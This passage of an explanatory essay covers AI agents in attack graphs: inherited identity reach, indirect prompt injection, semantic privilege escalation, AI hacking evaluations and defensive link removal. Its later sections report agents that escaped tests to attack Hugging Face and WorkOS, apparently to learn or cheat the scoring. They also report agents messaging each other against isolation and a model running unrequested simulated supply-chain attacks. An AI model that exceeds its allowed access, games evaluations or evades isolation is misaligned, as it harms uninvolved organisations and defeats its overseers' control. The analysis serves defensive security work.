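Her reach grows from one node to seven, including DESK and the support assistant. Her only new direct permission is to use that assistant, and nobody has changed permissions on the file server or the domain controller.

If Omar lets people use the assistant without signing in, anyone with the link can start the same path. That person would reach all eight nodes, because the help desk's rights also lead to DESK and from there to Ana's account. Shamir calls such an agent an "anonymous-to-authenticated bridge". An organisation may want an agent to be public, and a maker may have good reason to connect it with private credentials. The danger comes from combining the two settings, which different teams may review.

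### How much influence an invocation gives

These counts assume that whoever invokes the assistant can influence its actions enough to use Omar's access. This is plausible if HELPER runs whatever commands a user asks for on the machines Omar administers. If it only accepts a ticket number and returns the ticket's status, Ana gains no control over Omar's account, and the path to the domain controller would be false.

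Many assistants fall between these extremes. If HELPER could only reset the passwords of ordinary employees, the graph should link it to those employees' accounts instead of Omar's. An agent like Duffy's has read-only access to one service, so linking it to his whole account would overstate what its users could reach.

Permission to edit an agent usually gives more influence than permission to use it. Shamir points out that a co-author may be able to change an agent's instructions or tools while the agent keeps using someone else's credentials. A co-author of HELPER could replace the ticket lookup with a tool that runs commands, which would justify the acts-as link.

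People can also influence an agent through the material it reads. *Identity Security Insights 26.05*, from another security vendor, BeyondTrust, traces certain agents on Amazon's cloud to the storage that holds their reference documents and shows who else can write to it. Someone with that access could hide instructions in a document, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes such attacks to a common flaw in agents, which take in tool results without any mark of how far to trust them. The attack works only if the agent retrieves the document and follows the instructions, so a probability would describe this link better than a yes or no.

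### Blueprints and workflows

Some links give control of many agents at once. In Microsoft's Entra ID, each agent identity is created from an agent identity blueprint, a template that holds the credentials for all of its identities. The identities have no credentials of their own. To act as one of them, the blueprint's software authenticates with the blueprint's credential and obtains a token for that identity. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports a failed attempt to add credentials to an individual agent identity.

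The graph therefore has a link from the blueprint to each of its agent identities. If a blueprint has 20 identities, someone who obtains its credential can act as all 20 and use whatever each can reach. Shamir cites research in which such a compromise could extend to several organisations' directories. Microsoft says some permissions granted to the blueprint also apply to its agents, so one approval can extend the reach of all of them.

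The links don't run from an agent identity back to its blueprint, so a stolen token for one identity doesn't give control of the blueprint. But the software that runs the agent may hold the blueprint's credential, which it needs to obtain tokens. An intruder who takes over this software may therefore gain the other identities as well.

Agents can also start automated workflows. In Power Automate, Microsoft's service for building them, a workflow can start another workflow that has its own stored connections. If HELPER worked this way, Ana's path might begin

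Ana → HELPER → workflow → second workflow → Omar.

The final service would check Omar's rights and might not use Ana's identity in its decision. A search can follow this path if the graph includes every link.

It isn't obvious whose authority an agent should use at each step of a task. Tallam (2026) considers two simple rules in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. If every agent inherits all the rights of the person who started the task, most will have more than they need, but if each uses only its own identity, they may be unable to finish the work.

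Logs don't always show which actions an agent took. Microsoft says one of its main activity logs records agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users. An investigator has to combine that log with sign-in records to tell which entries came from agents.

### The agent as the starting point

An agent can also be the start of a path. Unlike an intruder, who must first gain a foothold, an agent begins inside the system with a valid credential and an approved reason to use it. In the example, HELPER's reach includes all seven original nodes if its tools let it use all of Omar's rights. This count doesn't measure what the agent is able or inclined to do.

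An agent can also do harm without gaining any new rights, by combining actions that it is allowed to take. Chu calls this semantic privilege escalation. Suppose an agent makes a sequence of tool calls *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, and let *S* be the set of effects within the intended scope of its authority. Semantic privilege escalation occurs when

the agent has authority for effect(*a*ᵢ), for every *i*,

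but effect(*a*₁ ∘ *a*₂ ∘ … ∘ *a*ₙ) is outside *S*.

The symbol ∘ here means that the calls happen in sequence. A system that checks each call separately will allow them all.

Suppose Dana asks an agent to summarize last week's maintenance for the staff news page. The agent has permission to read the maintenance notes and to publish on the page. Someone has left Dana's password in the notes, and the agent copies it into the summary. The agent has made only two calls, both permitted, and its own rights haven't changed, but every employee who reads the page can now log in as Dana and control the domain controller.

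Chu's definition depends on the intended scope but doesn't specify who decides it. If Dana had asked the agent to publish a temporary password for a training system, the agent could have made the same two kinds of call and done what she wanted. Telling the two cases apart requires some record of what she intended, as well as the list of permissions and tool calls.

Ji and colleagues offer a stricter standard. For each request, they assume a minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it and count any action outside this set as privilege escalation. They describe the set as "oracle-defined" and acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. The definition is also too broad if taken literally, because it would count an agent's needless second check of the date as privilege escalation.

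There may be no single minimal set of permissions for a task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, compare two ways of preparing the same report. An agent could process approved records locally, or it could retrieve a broader set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, even though the first produces an adequate report with less disclosure. In other cases, one plan needs sensitive local access and another needs outside disclosure, so neither is clearly less intrusive.

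Zhou and Zhang propose looking for a plan *π* that does the job well enough and satisfies

*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*,

where *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions the plan needs and *G* is the set available under the current grant. If the agent finds no such plan, it can ask for more access, suggest a reduced result or seek clarification.

This approach makes it clearer who decides the scope. The user delegates part of their authority for the task, within limits set by the organisation. Other sources can supply facts but can't extend the grant. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a trusted directory identifies Alice as the permitted recipient of a report. The agent then retrieves a document containing an instruction to send a copy to Bob, but the document has no authority to approve this. By the same reasoning, Dana could approve publishing a training password only if the organisation's rules allowed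 it.

The scope is easiest to enforce when someone has stated it exactly. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates the purchase to two other agents and allows each to buy one. If both do, each stays within its own limit, but together they buy twice what the user authorised. Software can detect this by keeping a shared count, but it is much harder for software to detect violations of an instruction such as "use good judgement about what to publish".

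Ji and colleagues also assume that agents don't escalate their privileges unless hostile input prompts them to. This is a reasonable way to limit a study of attacks, but it excludes an agent that exceeds its task on its own initiative. Tests under this assumption therefore provide little evidence of how well a defence would work against such an agent.

### Access that a static map leaves out

A map made before a task begins can become incomplete while the agent is working, partly because new identities can appear. Semperis' *Understanding Microsoft Agent Identity Platform* found that every blueprint by default has permission to create more agent identities, and its testers could not revoke this permission. Microsoft also lists many products that let employees create agents, and these products can add blueprints, identities and user accounts to the directory.

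Agents also acquire things as they work, such as a password in a file or a token from another agent. If HELPER starts with reach *R*({HELPER}) and acquires a set of credentials *C*, its reach becomes

*R*({HELPER} ∪ *C*).

As with Ana and Ben's pooled access, this can be larger than HELPER's reach and *C*'s reach put together. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent can also keep a stored copy of data after losing access to the source. An updated map would show that the agent had lost access to the original, but not that it still had the copy.

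Access can also continue after an administrator withdraws it. Tallam cites Parakhin's analysis of tokens that remain valid until a fixed time. If an agent makes *v* calls per second and its token has *T* seconds left when its access is withdrawn, it can make up to *v* × *T* unauthorized calls. With an hour left, an agent making ten calls per second could make 36,000 calls, while a person acting once a minute could take 60 actions. A map of current permissions would show no access in either case.

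A new tool, or an existing one whose behaviour changes, can create a link that the map doesn't have if this happens after the scan. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted inputs stay the same. They suggest keeping a description of each tool's possible effects and, whenever the tool changes, rechecking whether the agent's grant covers them.

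An agent may also find an unrecorded software flaw, which neither MulVAL nor BloodHound would include. Chu reports that Kang and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4 that exploited 87% of a set of publicly known but unrepaired flaws, and that teams of agents later exploited flaws that had not been public. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results don't show the limits of current agents.

Faults can widen access even when nobody changes a permission. Tallam describes a business AI platform that was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When it failed to connect a session to its workspace, it silently gave the user broader access, and later requests reached resources outside the intended boundary without any attacker being involved. The engineers fixed the fault by making such requests fail. A map based on the platform's intended settings would have shown the narrower access throughout.

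SpecterOps draws an acts-as link only after confirming that the agent uses an identity other than the invoking user's. It also omits several kinds of access to shared connections and workflows because it can't yet collect or validate the data reliably. These choices reduce false paths, but a path from an agent to an important server may exist even if a search finds none.

Monitoring agents' actions can't replace the map, because an agent may never use some of its access. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend testing unused permissions as well as recording what agents do. HELPER might answer a thousand support requests without opening anything on the file server, but Omar's credentials would still let it open files there on the next request.

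## How far AI agents have extended their access

Whether the model behind HELPER could get to the domain controller, and whether it would try without being told to, depends on the model's ability and conduct as well as HELPER's reach. Evidence on both emerged in 2026. Security testers and attackers instructed AI agents to break into networks, and in several incidents agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to enter. The most useful cases are those in which one gain in access made the next possible, because they show how access compounds.

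### Instructed attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours. The models AISI tested started with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack.

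In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at that limit, so in some of the unfinished attempts the model may have run out of tokens rather than reached a step it couldn't complete.

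In May, The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, their nine total successes would still be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

The attack succeeds only if every step does. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, with a chance *p* of success at each, the chance of finishing would be *p*³². The two results would then imply

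3 of 10: *p* = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.96

6 of 10: *p* = 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.98.

On these assumptions, an improvement of two percentage points per step doubles the rate of complete success. This is only an illustration, and AISI's averages don't fit it. If every step were equally likely to fail and an attempt ended at its first failure, the unfinished attempts would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The ten attempts in April completed about 220 steps in total. The three full successes account for 96 of these, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18. The model probably completed the early steps easily and then reached a few much harder ones. It could also retry a failed step, so 96% isn't the chance that any single action works.

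The Last Ones was an easy target in other respects. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. SpecterOps helped build it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separate Active Directory installations, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include endpoint security software and a dedicated workstation for privileged administration. The models started on a machine with network access but no domain credentials, and had to obtain the stored password data of the research domain's built-in administrator.

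AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
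| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault unrelated to the attack cut short one further run of GPT-6 Astra. Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave some doubt about reliability, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of that result.

A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services that they should have reached only after taking over machines at the edge of the network. The result is therefore weak evidence about breaking in from outside, but better evidence about what an agent can do once inside, where an organisation's own agents begin. Those agents also start with a valid credential, which the models in the test did not have.

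Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route to its target. The models found routes anyway, partly by devising techniques during the test. An agent that can invent techniques can reach more than an attack graph built from known kinds of link shows.

No security team watched the network or responded to alarms. AISI also switched off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. The network had no cloud identity service, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have passed the kind of login check that blocked Storm-0501's direct route.

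Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can evade a capable security team or reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy lacked the accounts and forgotten permissions that real networks accumulate over years.

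### Attackers who use agents

Real attackers were using AI agents by the second half of 2026, often through a program called ARTEX. Its author published it in July for authorised security testing. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. According to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, ARTEX keeps two graphs. One records the target's machines and services, and the other the goals, the steps already tried and the weaknesses found. A planning agent uses the second graph to choose the next task, and each result updates both graphs. ARTEX builds its map during the attack, while a defender using BloodHound tries to complete the map beforehand.

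In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, the credentials a program uses to identify itself to other services. Agents then used these secrets to act inside the organisations that owned them.

In one case, an agent searched public code, found a leaked secret, and used it to sign in as the application the secret belonged to. That application had permission to read a cloud key store, which holds credentials for other systems. The agent went from searching to taking data from the store in five minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, written from the viewpoint of a company that sells tools for finding such leaks, adds that a batch of the agent's requests failed at first, and that the agent corrected them without human help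 and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes is the time for one observed case, not an average. Help Net Security places the case in a campaign built on ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributes it only to agentic software in general. An agent this fast comes closer to the intruder in Dunagan and colleagues' calculation, who acts immediately at every login.

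Other cases differ widely in speed:

| Starting point | Access gained | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A secret leaked on GitHub | Data from a cloud key store | 5 minutes |
| A captured account | "Deep system access" | 15 minutes |
| Targeting, with no access yet | Privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| An unused cloud key | About ten cloud accounts | 44 hours |

The 15-minute case comes from Google's researchers, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The phrase "deep system access" could mean several things. The three-hour case involved Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in one of the group's campaigns. The 44-hour case, which Black Engineer associates with the security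 company Barracuda, is the closest to an identity snowball. The agents moved through a series of systems and login tokens until someone detected them. Black Engineer's account is brief and second-hand, so the details are uncertain.

In all four cases, someone had asked for the intrusion, so they are evidence of ability. They are also all successes, and fast successes attract attention. A campaign described by the security company CrowdStrike gives a rough idea of how often attempts fail. A group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, or fewer than 5%. The true number may be higher, since some intrusions probably went unnoticed. A person also steered the agents at key points, so the campaign doesn't show what the agents could have done alone.

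These attacks are often easy to notice. ARTEX doesn't conceal its activity by default, and its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. The NCSC says such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may not.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest case of agents extending their access without being asked happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. The agents got out of their test environment and attacked the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

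Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents took their first action on 9 July at 02:28 UTC and their last on 13 July at 14:14 UTC. In those four and a half days they carried out about 17,600 actions, most of them in a single day.

Two later accounts explain how one gain led to the next. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* describes the order of the steps, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* combines what the two companies disclosed:

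1. The agents took over a machine on the internet that belonged to someone else and used it as a base.
2. From there, they used flaws in Hugging Face's system for processing datasets to gain a foothold in its production environment.
3. Credentials available at the foothold led to control of the underlying machine.
4. The agents found more credentials, including one that worked across many systems when it could have been limited to one.
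5. A stolen key for the company's private network let them join that network.

This is an identity snowball, but with the credentials of automated services instead of people's logins. The fourth step extends access the most, because in an attack graph a credential that works everywhere adds a link from the machine that stores it to every system that accepts it. According to OpenAI's account, as reported in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents gained administrator rights over several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours.

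Akamai notes that none of the methods was new. Most of the actions also failed, as Fortune (2026) reports. Failure costs an automated attacker little. Suppose a step works only once in 100 tries. If the tries are independent, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of producing a success:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour over the whole period, so they could have made 300 tries in about two hours. Real attempts aren't independent, since one that fails because access is blocked will keep failing. But if nobody reacts to the failures, an agent may still be able to use a link that a human intruder would abandon as too unreliable.

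Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and cut off network access, but the last action of the intrusion came after that. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attackers.

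Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models, public datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). A boundary may have protected this public material, or the agents may have had no use for it. A log of successful actions doesn't show whether an untouched system was out of reach, too hard to enter or irrelevant to what an agent was doing.

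Hugging Face and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave somewhat different explanations for why the agents accessed Hugging Face's systems, but in both accounts the access was a means to another goal. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to cheat. It inferred that they expected to find the benchmark's models, datasets and reference solutions on its systems (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

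METR also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the test was supposed to keep them apart. Pooled access is therefore a practical concern, since one agent may find a credential that another needs for its next step.

### Escalation without an adversary

The Hugging Face intrusion is a counterexample to Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents escalate their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. OpenAI had set the agents a legitimate test. No outsider had planted an instruction to attack Hugging Face, so a defence that scans agents' input for malicious instructions would have found none.

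In another case, in the autumn, a security researcher was running benchmark tests with ARTEX when an agent left its isolated environment. It entered an internal sales application at WorkOS, which provides services to software developers, and obtained customer data. WorkOS called the contact unintended and acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the requests. The breach was serious, but there is no sign that it gave the agent access to further systems, as the Hugging Face credentials had.

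A single case shows that an AI agent can extend its access, but a designer also needs to know how often this happens. AISI tried to measure this in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack compromises software or a service in order to reach the people or systems that depend on it. AISI asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Another language model simulated their surroundings, so their actions had no effect on real systems.

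GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than either of the two earlier OpenAI models that AISI tested. It completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These rates can't be applied directly to other settings. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. A model may also act differently in a simulated environment than in a real one.

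Other agents stopped after a first gain, or before using it. In May 2026, the testing firm Irregular ran a security test in which Google's Gemini entered three real companies' systems. According to *Gemini hacked three companies*, an opinion column in SC Media, the model used working credentials from public code in two cases and guessed a password in the third. Gemini had crossed the same kind of boundary as OpenAI's agents, but Google said it stopped once it was inside. The incident doesn't show how far the credentials could have taken it.

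A test by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, separates two more stages, finding credentials and using them. Its researchers gave an agent running on ARTEX a simulated code repository that contained nine credentials. Some prompts asked the agent to look for secrets, while others asked only for a security assessment. The agent began looking for credentials within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt hadn't mentioned them. It found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated, but the model then declined to use them.

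Looking for credentials is a sensible part of a security assessment, so the search alone is weak evidence that the agent was after more access. Its refusal to use the credentials is more informative, because they could have given it more access. In Microsoft's five-minute case, the agent also found a credential, but it used it to sign in and went on to the key store.

### Safeguards, tasks and missing totals

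The strongest results come from models without their usual protections. AISI disabled the safeguards on the models that solved Zero Energy, and OpenAI had switched off safety filters for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Testers have good reason to do this, because a refusal would hide what a model can do. But the resulting success rates don't apply to the public versions of the same models. Organisations also can't assume that the public versions would always refuse. Attackers who used ARTEX evidently found models that would carry out their instructions.

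The tasks were also unusual, because the agents in the Hugging Face, WorkOS and Gemini cases, and in AISI's simulations, were taking part in cybersecurity tests. Their job was often to break into something, and they broke into the wrong target. An agent that answers support tickets has no such instruction, so it has less reason to try to get past a barrier. It might still try if the barrier prevented it from finishing a task, but these cases provide little evidence of how often that would happen.

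There is also no reliable way to calculate how often these incidents occur, because nobody has published the number of comparable tasks in which agents stayed within their limits. Three break-ins would be alarming among 100 such tasks and much less so among a million. METR's count of 700 agents out of 1,200 does not mean that an agent has a 58% chance of attacking. The agents worked in the same evaluation and exchanged messages, so one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. For estimating how often such attacks begin, the whole group is closer to a single observation than to 1,200 independent ones.

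Files, credentials and control of machines are useful for many goals, including harmless ones, which is a reason to expect some agents to seek more access. An agent whose task is blocked may find that the most direct way to finish it is to use access it was never meant to have. Whether it does so depends on the model, its instructions and safeguards, and how much the extra access would help. How much an agent can reach determines how much harm could follow, but doesn't by itself predict whether the agent will seek that access.

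A measure of conduct would have to count opportunities as well as incidents:

rate = (tasks in which the agent took access nobody had requested) / (tasks in which such access was available and useful).

For HELPER, the denominator would include every ticket that Omar's rights on the file server could help resolve but that didn't require them. A thousand password resets would not count, because opening the file server wouldn't help with any of them. Even if HELPER had a clean record on those resets, Omar would not know what it would do on the first ticket where it could use Dana's session as a shortcut.

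## Removing links to limit reach

Omar can't be sure what HELPER would do with Dana's session on the file server, but he doesn't have to predict it if Dana never logs in there. Removing a link stops both intruders and agents, whatever they would have tried. It can also stop someone from doing their job, so an organisation has to choose carefully which links to remove.

### Comparing cuts in the example network

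In the original example network, without HELPER, 27 of the 42 ordered pairs of nodes are connected, meaning the first node can reach the second. The table shows the effect of removing each link on its own.

| Link removed | Connected pairs left | Nodes that still reach DC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 6 | – |
| Omar → Helpdesk | 13 | 3 | Omar can't do his job |
| Helpdesk → FILES | 15 | 2 | The help desk can't maintain the file server |
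| DESK → Omar | 16 | 4 | Omar has to repair Ana's computer without logging in to it |
| FILES → Dana | 17 | 1 | Dana has to log in elsewhere |
| Ana → DESK | 21 | 5 | Ana can't install her own software |
| Dana → DC | 21 | 0 | Nobody can run the domain controller |
| Helpdesk → DESK | 22 | 6 | The help desk can't maintain the desktops |
| DESK → Ana | 24 | 6 | Ana can't work at her computer |

Removing Omar from the help desk disconnects the most pairs, but Helpdesk, FILES and Dana can still reach the domain controller. The group is then empty, but the next technician to join it will have the path Omar had. Ending Dana's logins to the file server leaves more pairs connected, but then only Dana can reach the domain controller. She can still change the server's settings from her own computer, which gives the server only a service ticket.

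Removing more links does not necessarily limit reach more. Removing both Helpdesk → DESK and DESK → Ana leaves 21 connected pairs, and all six nodes can still reach the domain controller. Removing only FILES → Dana leaves fewer connected pairs and fewer nodes that can reach the domain controller.

The benefit of removing a link also depends on what other routes exist. If the help desk could reset Dana's password, removing FILES → Dana would leave five nodes able to reach the domain controller instead of one. The organisation would also have to remove the help desk's right to reset her password.

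### Finding cuts in a large network

Dunagan and colleagues built Heat-ray to find links worth removing in a network too large to check by hand. In each round, it proposes changes, an administrator accepts or rejects them, and Heat-ray uses those decisions to adjust its next proposals.

The proposals come from a search for a sparse cut, a set of links that costs little to remove and separates many machines from one another. The ideal cut minimises

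(total cost of the removed links) / (number of machine pairs separated).

The example network has three connected pairs of machines: DESK to FILES, DESK to DC, and FILES to DC. Removing any one of the five links on the path from DESK to DC separates two of these pairs. If every link costs 1 to remove, all five have the same ratio of cost to pairs separated, 1/2, so the shape of the network gives no reason to prefer one. If Dana's login costs only 0.1 to remove, its ratio falls to 0.05 and it becomes the clear choice.

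Finding the ideal cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large network. Heat-ray therefore makes an estimate. It samples starting points, searches outwards from them, and measures the benefit of removing a link *e* as

*b*(*e*) = the number of shortest paths that cross *e*.

The search uses at most 1,000 starting points and covers at most 1,000 nodes from each. The whole calculation takes just under a minute. Without sampling, the path searches alone would take more than 10,000 times as long.

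An administrator can't put a cost on each of 4.5 million links, so Heat-ray learns the costs from the administrator's decisions. It describes each link by 12 counts, such as the number of machines that link to its start, and estimates the cost as a weighted sum:

*c*(*e*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁ + … + *w*₁₂*f*₁₂.

A removal's cost to the organisation is presumably lower than its benefit if the administrator accepts it, and higher if the administrator rejects it. Heat-ray sets the weights so that, as far as possible, *b*(*e*) − *c*(*e*) is at least 1 for accepted removals and at most −1 for rejected ones. In the researchers' test, it learned to assign a high cost to removing individual people's administrator rights and a low cost to removing logins.

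Each round produced 900 proposals. Many covered a group of links, such as those from one group to all the machines it administers. Over ten rounds, the researchers accepted 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals, which took less than three hours. After each round, they measured how many of 1,000 randomly chosen machines could still reach more than 1,000 others. They also compared Heat-ray with simple rules that rank groups or accounts by their number of links, regardless of where those links lead.

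| Changes made | Machines per 1,000 that reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Heat-ray, one round | 453 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |
| Remove rights from groups with many members and many machines | More than 503 |
| Limit logins by accounts that log in to and administer many machines | More than 776 |
| Both rules together | More than 240 |

The group rule removed administrator rights from 167 groups, slightly more than the 160 that Heat-ray found, but it left the logins unchanged. Each rule left one kind of route open. Even together, the two rules did much worse than Heat-ray, although the comparison isn't quite equal because Heat-ray could propose 3,000 individual links in addition to the 6,000 groups of links that the rules could propose between them.

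Learning each link's cost helped mainly in the middle rounds. When the researchers gave every link the same cost instead, 2.6% more machines kept their large reach in the first two rounds, because the worst links were obvious. The difference averaged 21.4% over the next six rounds.

The fall from 981 to 41 was calculated on the graph and does not measure how many attacks were prevented. The researchers judged the proposals by guidelines they had worked out with the organisation's administrators, then recalculated everyone's reach as if the accepted changes were in place. The organisation fixed some of the problems they found, but the figure of 41 is based on the assumption that it made every accepted change and that nobody later recreated the links by logging in to the wrong machine.

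Many of the changes would have disrupted little useful work. When the researchers removed a very large group's administrator rights on a machine, they let members who had logged in there keep theirs. Under other changes, powerful administrators would log in only to their own computers.

Some automated tasks log in to many machines with one powerful account. Such a task can instead use a service ticket to create a temporary account on each machine, run under that account, and delete it afterwards. No machine then receives a credential that gives access to the others. The researchers converted one existing script to this method with fewer than 20 lines of new code.

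Some large reach will probably remain in any organisation, because people with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere.

### Blocking the shortest paths

Heat-ray is designed to break up the whole network. A defender who mainly wants to protect the domain controller can instead concentrate on the paths that lead there. Shortest-path interdiction is the problem of choosing which links to block so that the shortest remaining path is as long as possible.

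Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, treat it as a game. The defender blocks up to *b* links. The intruder then starts at one of *s* entry points, chosen at random, and takes the shortest path still open. Each link has a 95% chance of working, so a path of *x* links succeeds with probability 0.95ˣ. If ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest open path from entry point *i*, the defender minimises the intruder's average chance of success:

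(1/*s*) × (0.95^ℓ₁ + 0.95^ℓ₂ + … + 0.95^ℓₛ).

An entry point with no open path contributes zero. Ana's six-link path would succeed about 74% of the time. Each added link reduces a path's chance of success by only 5%, so in this model closing a route completely is usually far better than lengthening it.

Repeatedly blocking whichever single link helps most can go badly wrong when two links are substitutes. For example, suppose three clerks each administer the same server, two domain administrators have logged in there, and the defender can block two links. Ending one administrator's login achieves nothing, because the intruder can use the other's. The one-at-a-time method therefore removes two clerks' rights to the server, which leaves the third clerk with a three-link path. If each link works with probability 0.95 and the intruder is equally likely to start from any of the three clerks, the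 average chance of success is 0.95³ / 3 ≈ 0.29. Ending both administrators' logins would have reduced it to zero.

Checking every combination of links is infeasible in a large network, since there are about 10³⁶ ways to choose 10 links from 18,795. The problem is NP-hard in general, and Guo and colleagues proved that it remains hard even if every attack path is short.

Real networks may be easier than the worst case if they resemble trees. In a tree, each node has only one route to the target, so the one-at-a-time method gives the best answer. Active Directory often follows the organisation chart, with separate branches for departments such as marketing and human resources. Extra links appear when, say, someone in human resources needs data from a marketing computer. One of the paper's algorithms takes time that grows with 3ʰ, where *h* is the number of links beyond those of a tree. This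 factor is 59,049 with 10 extra links, which a computer can handle easily, but about 10¹⁹ with 40.

The researchers tested their methods on an artificial network with 5,997 nodes, of which only 339 had a path to the target. With five entry points, blocking the best ten links reduced the intruder's average chance of success to 0.308, compared with 0.483 for the one-at-a-time method. That method found the best ten links in one of ten trials.

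In a later model, the intruder can choose the best entry point as well as the best path. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the choice of which links to block by finding stretches where each node has only one outgoing link. Blocking one link closes the whole stretch, so there is never a reason to block two. The best link to block is the last one that the organisation can do without, because this also stops an intruder who enters the stretch partway along. The algorithms then choose between stretches instead of individual links.

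With this method, a desktop computer took 0.03 seconds to find the best ten links to block in an artificial network of 12,001 nodes. Blocking them reduced the intruder's chance of success to 0.117, compared with 0.376 for the one-at-a-time method. With only five links to block, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.373 and 0.376. Blocking five more links did not improve the one-at-a-time method's result, probably because the intruder had several equally good paths and no single block could close them all.

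These tests used artificial networks generated by two programs, because organisations keep their real graphs secret. The chances of failure were also assumptions. Real networks may be much less like trees. The full graph that Dunagan and colleagues studied had about 4.2 million more links than a tree with the same number of nodes, although many of those links would not lead to a given target.

### When administrators have to approve each change

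The interdiction models assume that the defender already knows which links the organisation can do without. Finding out takes an administrator's time, so Ngo designed a method that needs as few questions as possible. For each question, the administrator sees a whole attack path and chooses one link on it to remove. The method then searches for another path, and stops when none is left or when it reaches a limit on the number of questions.

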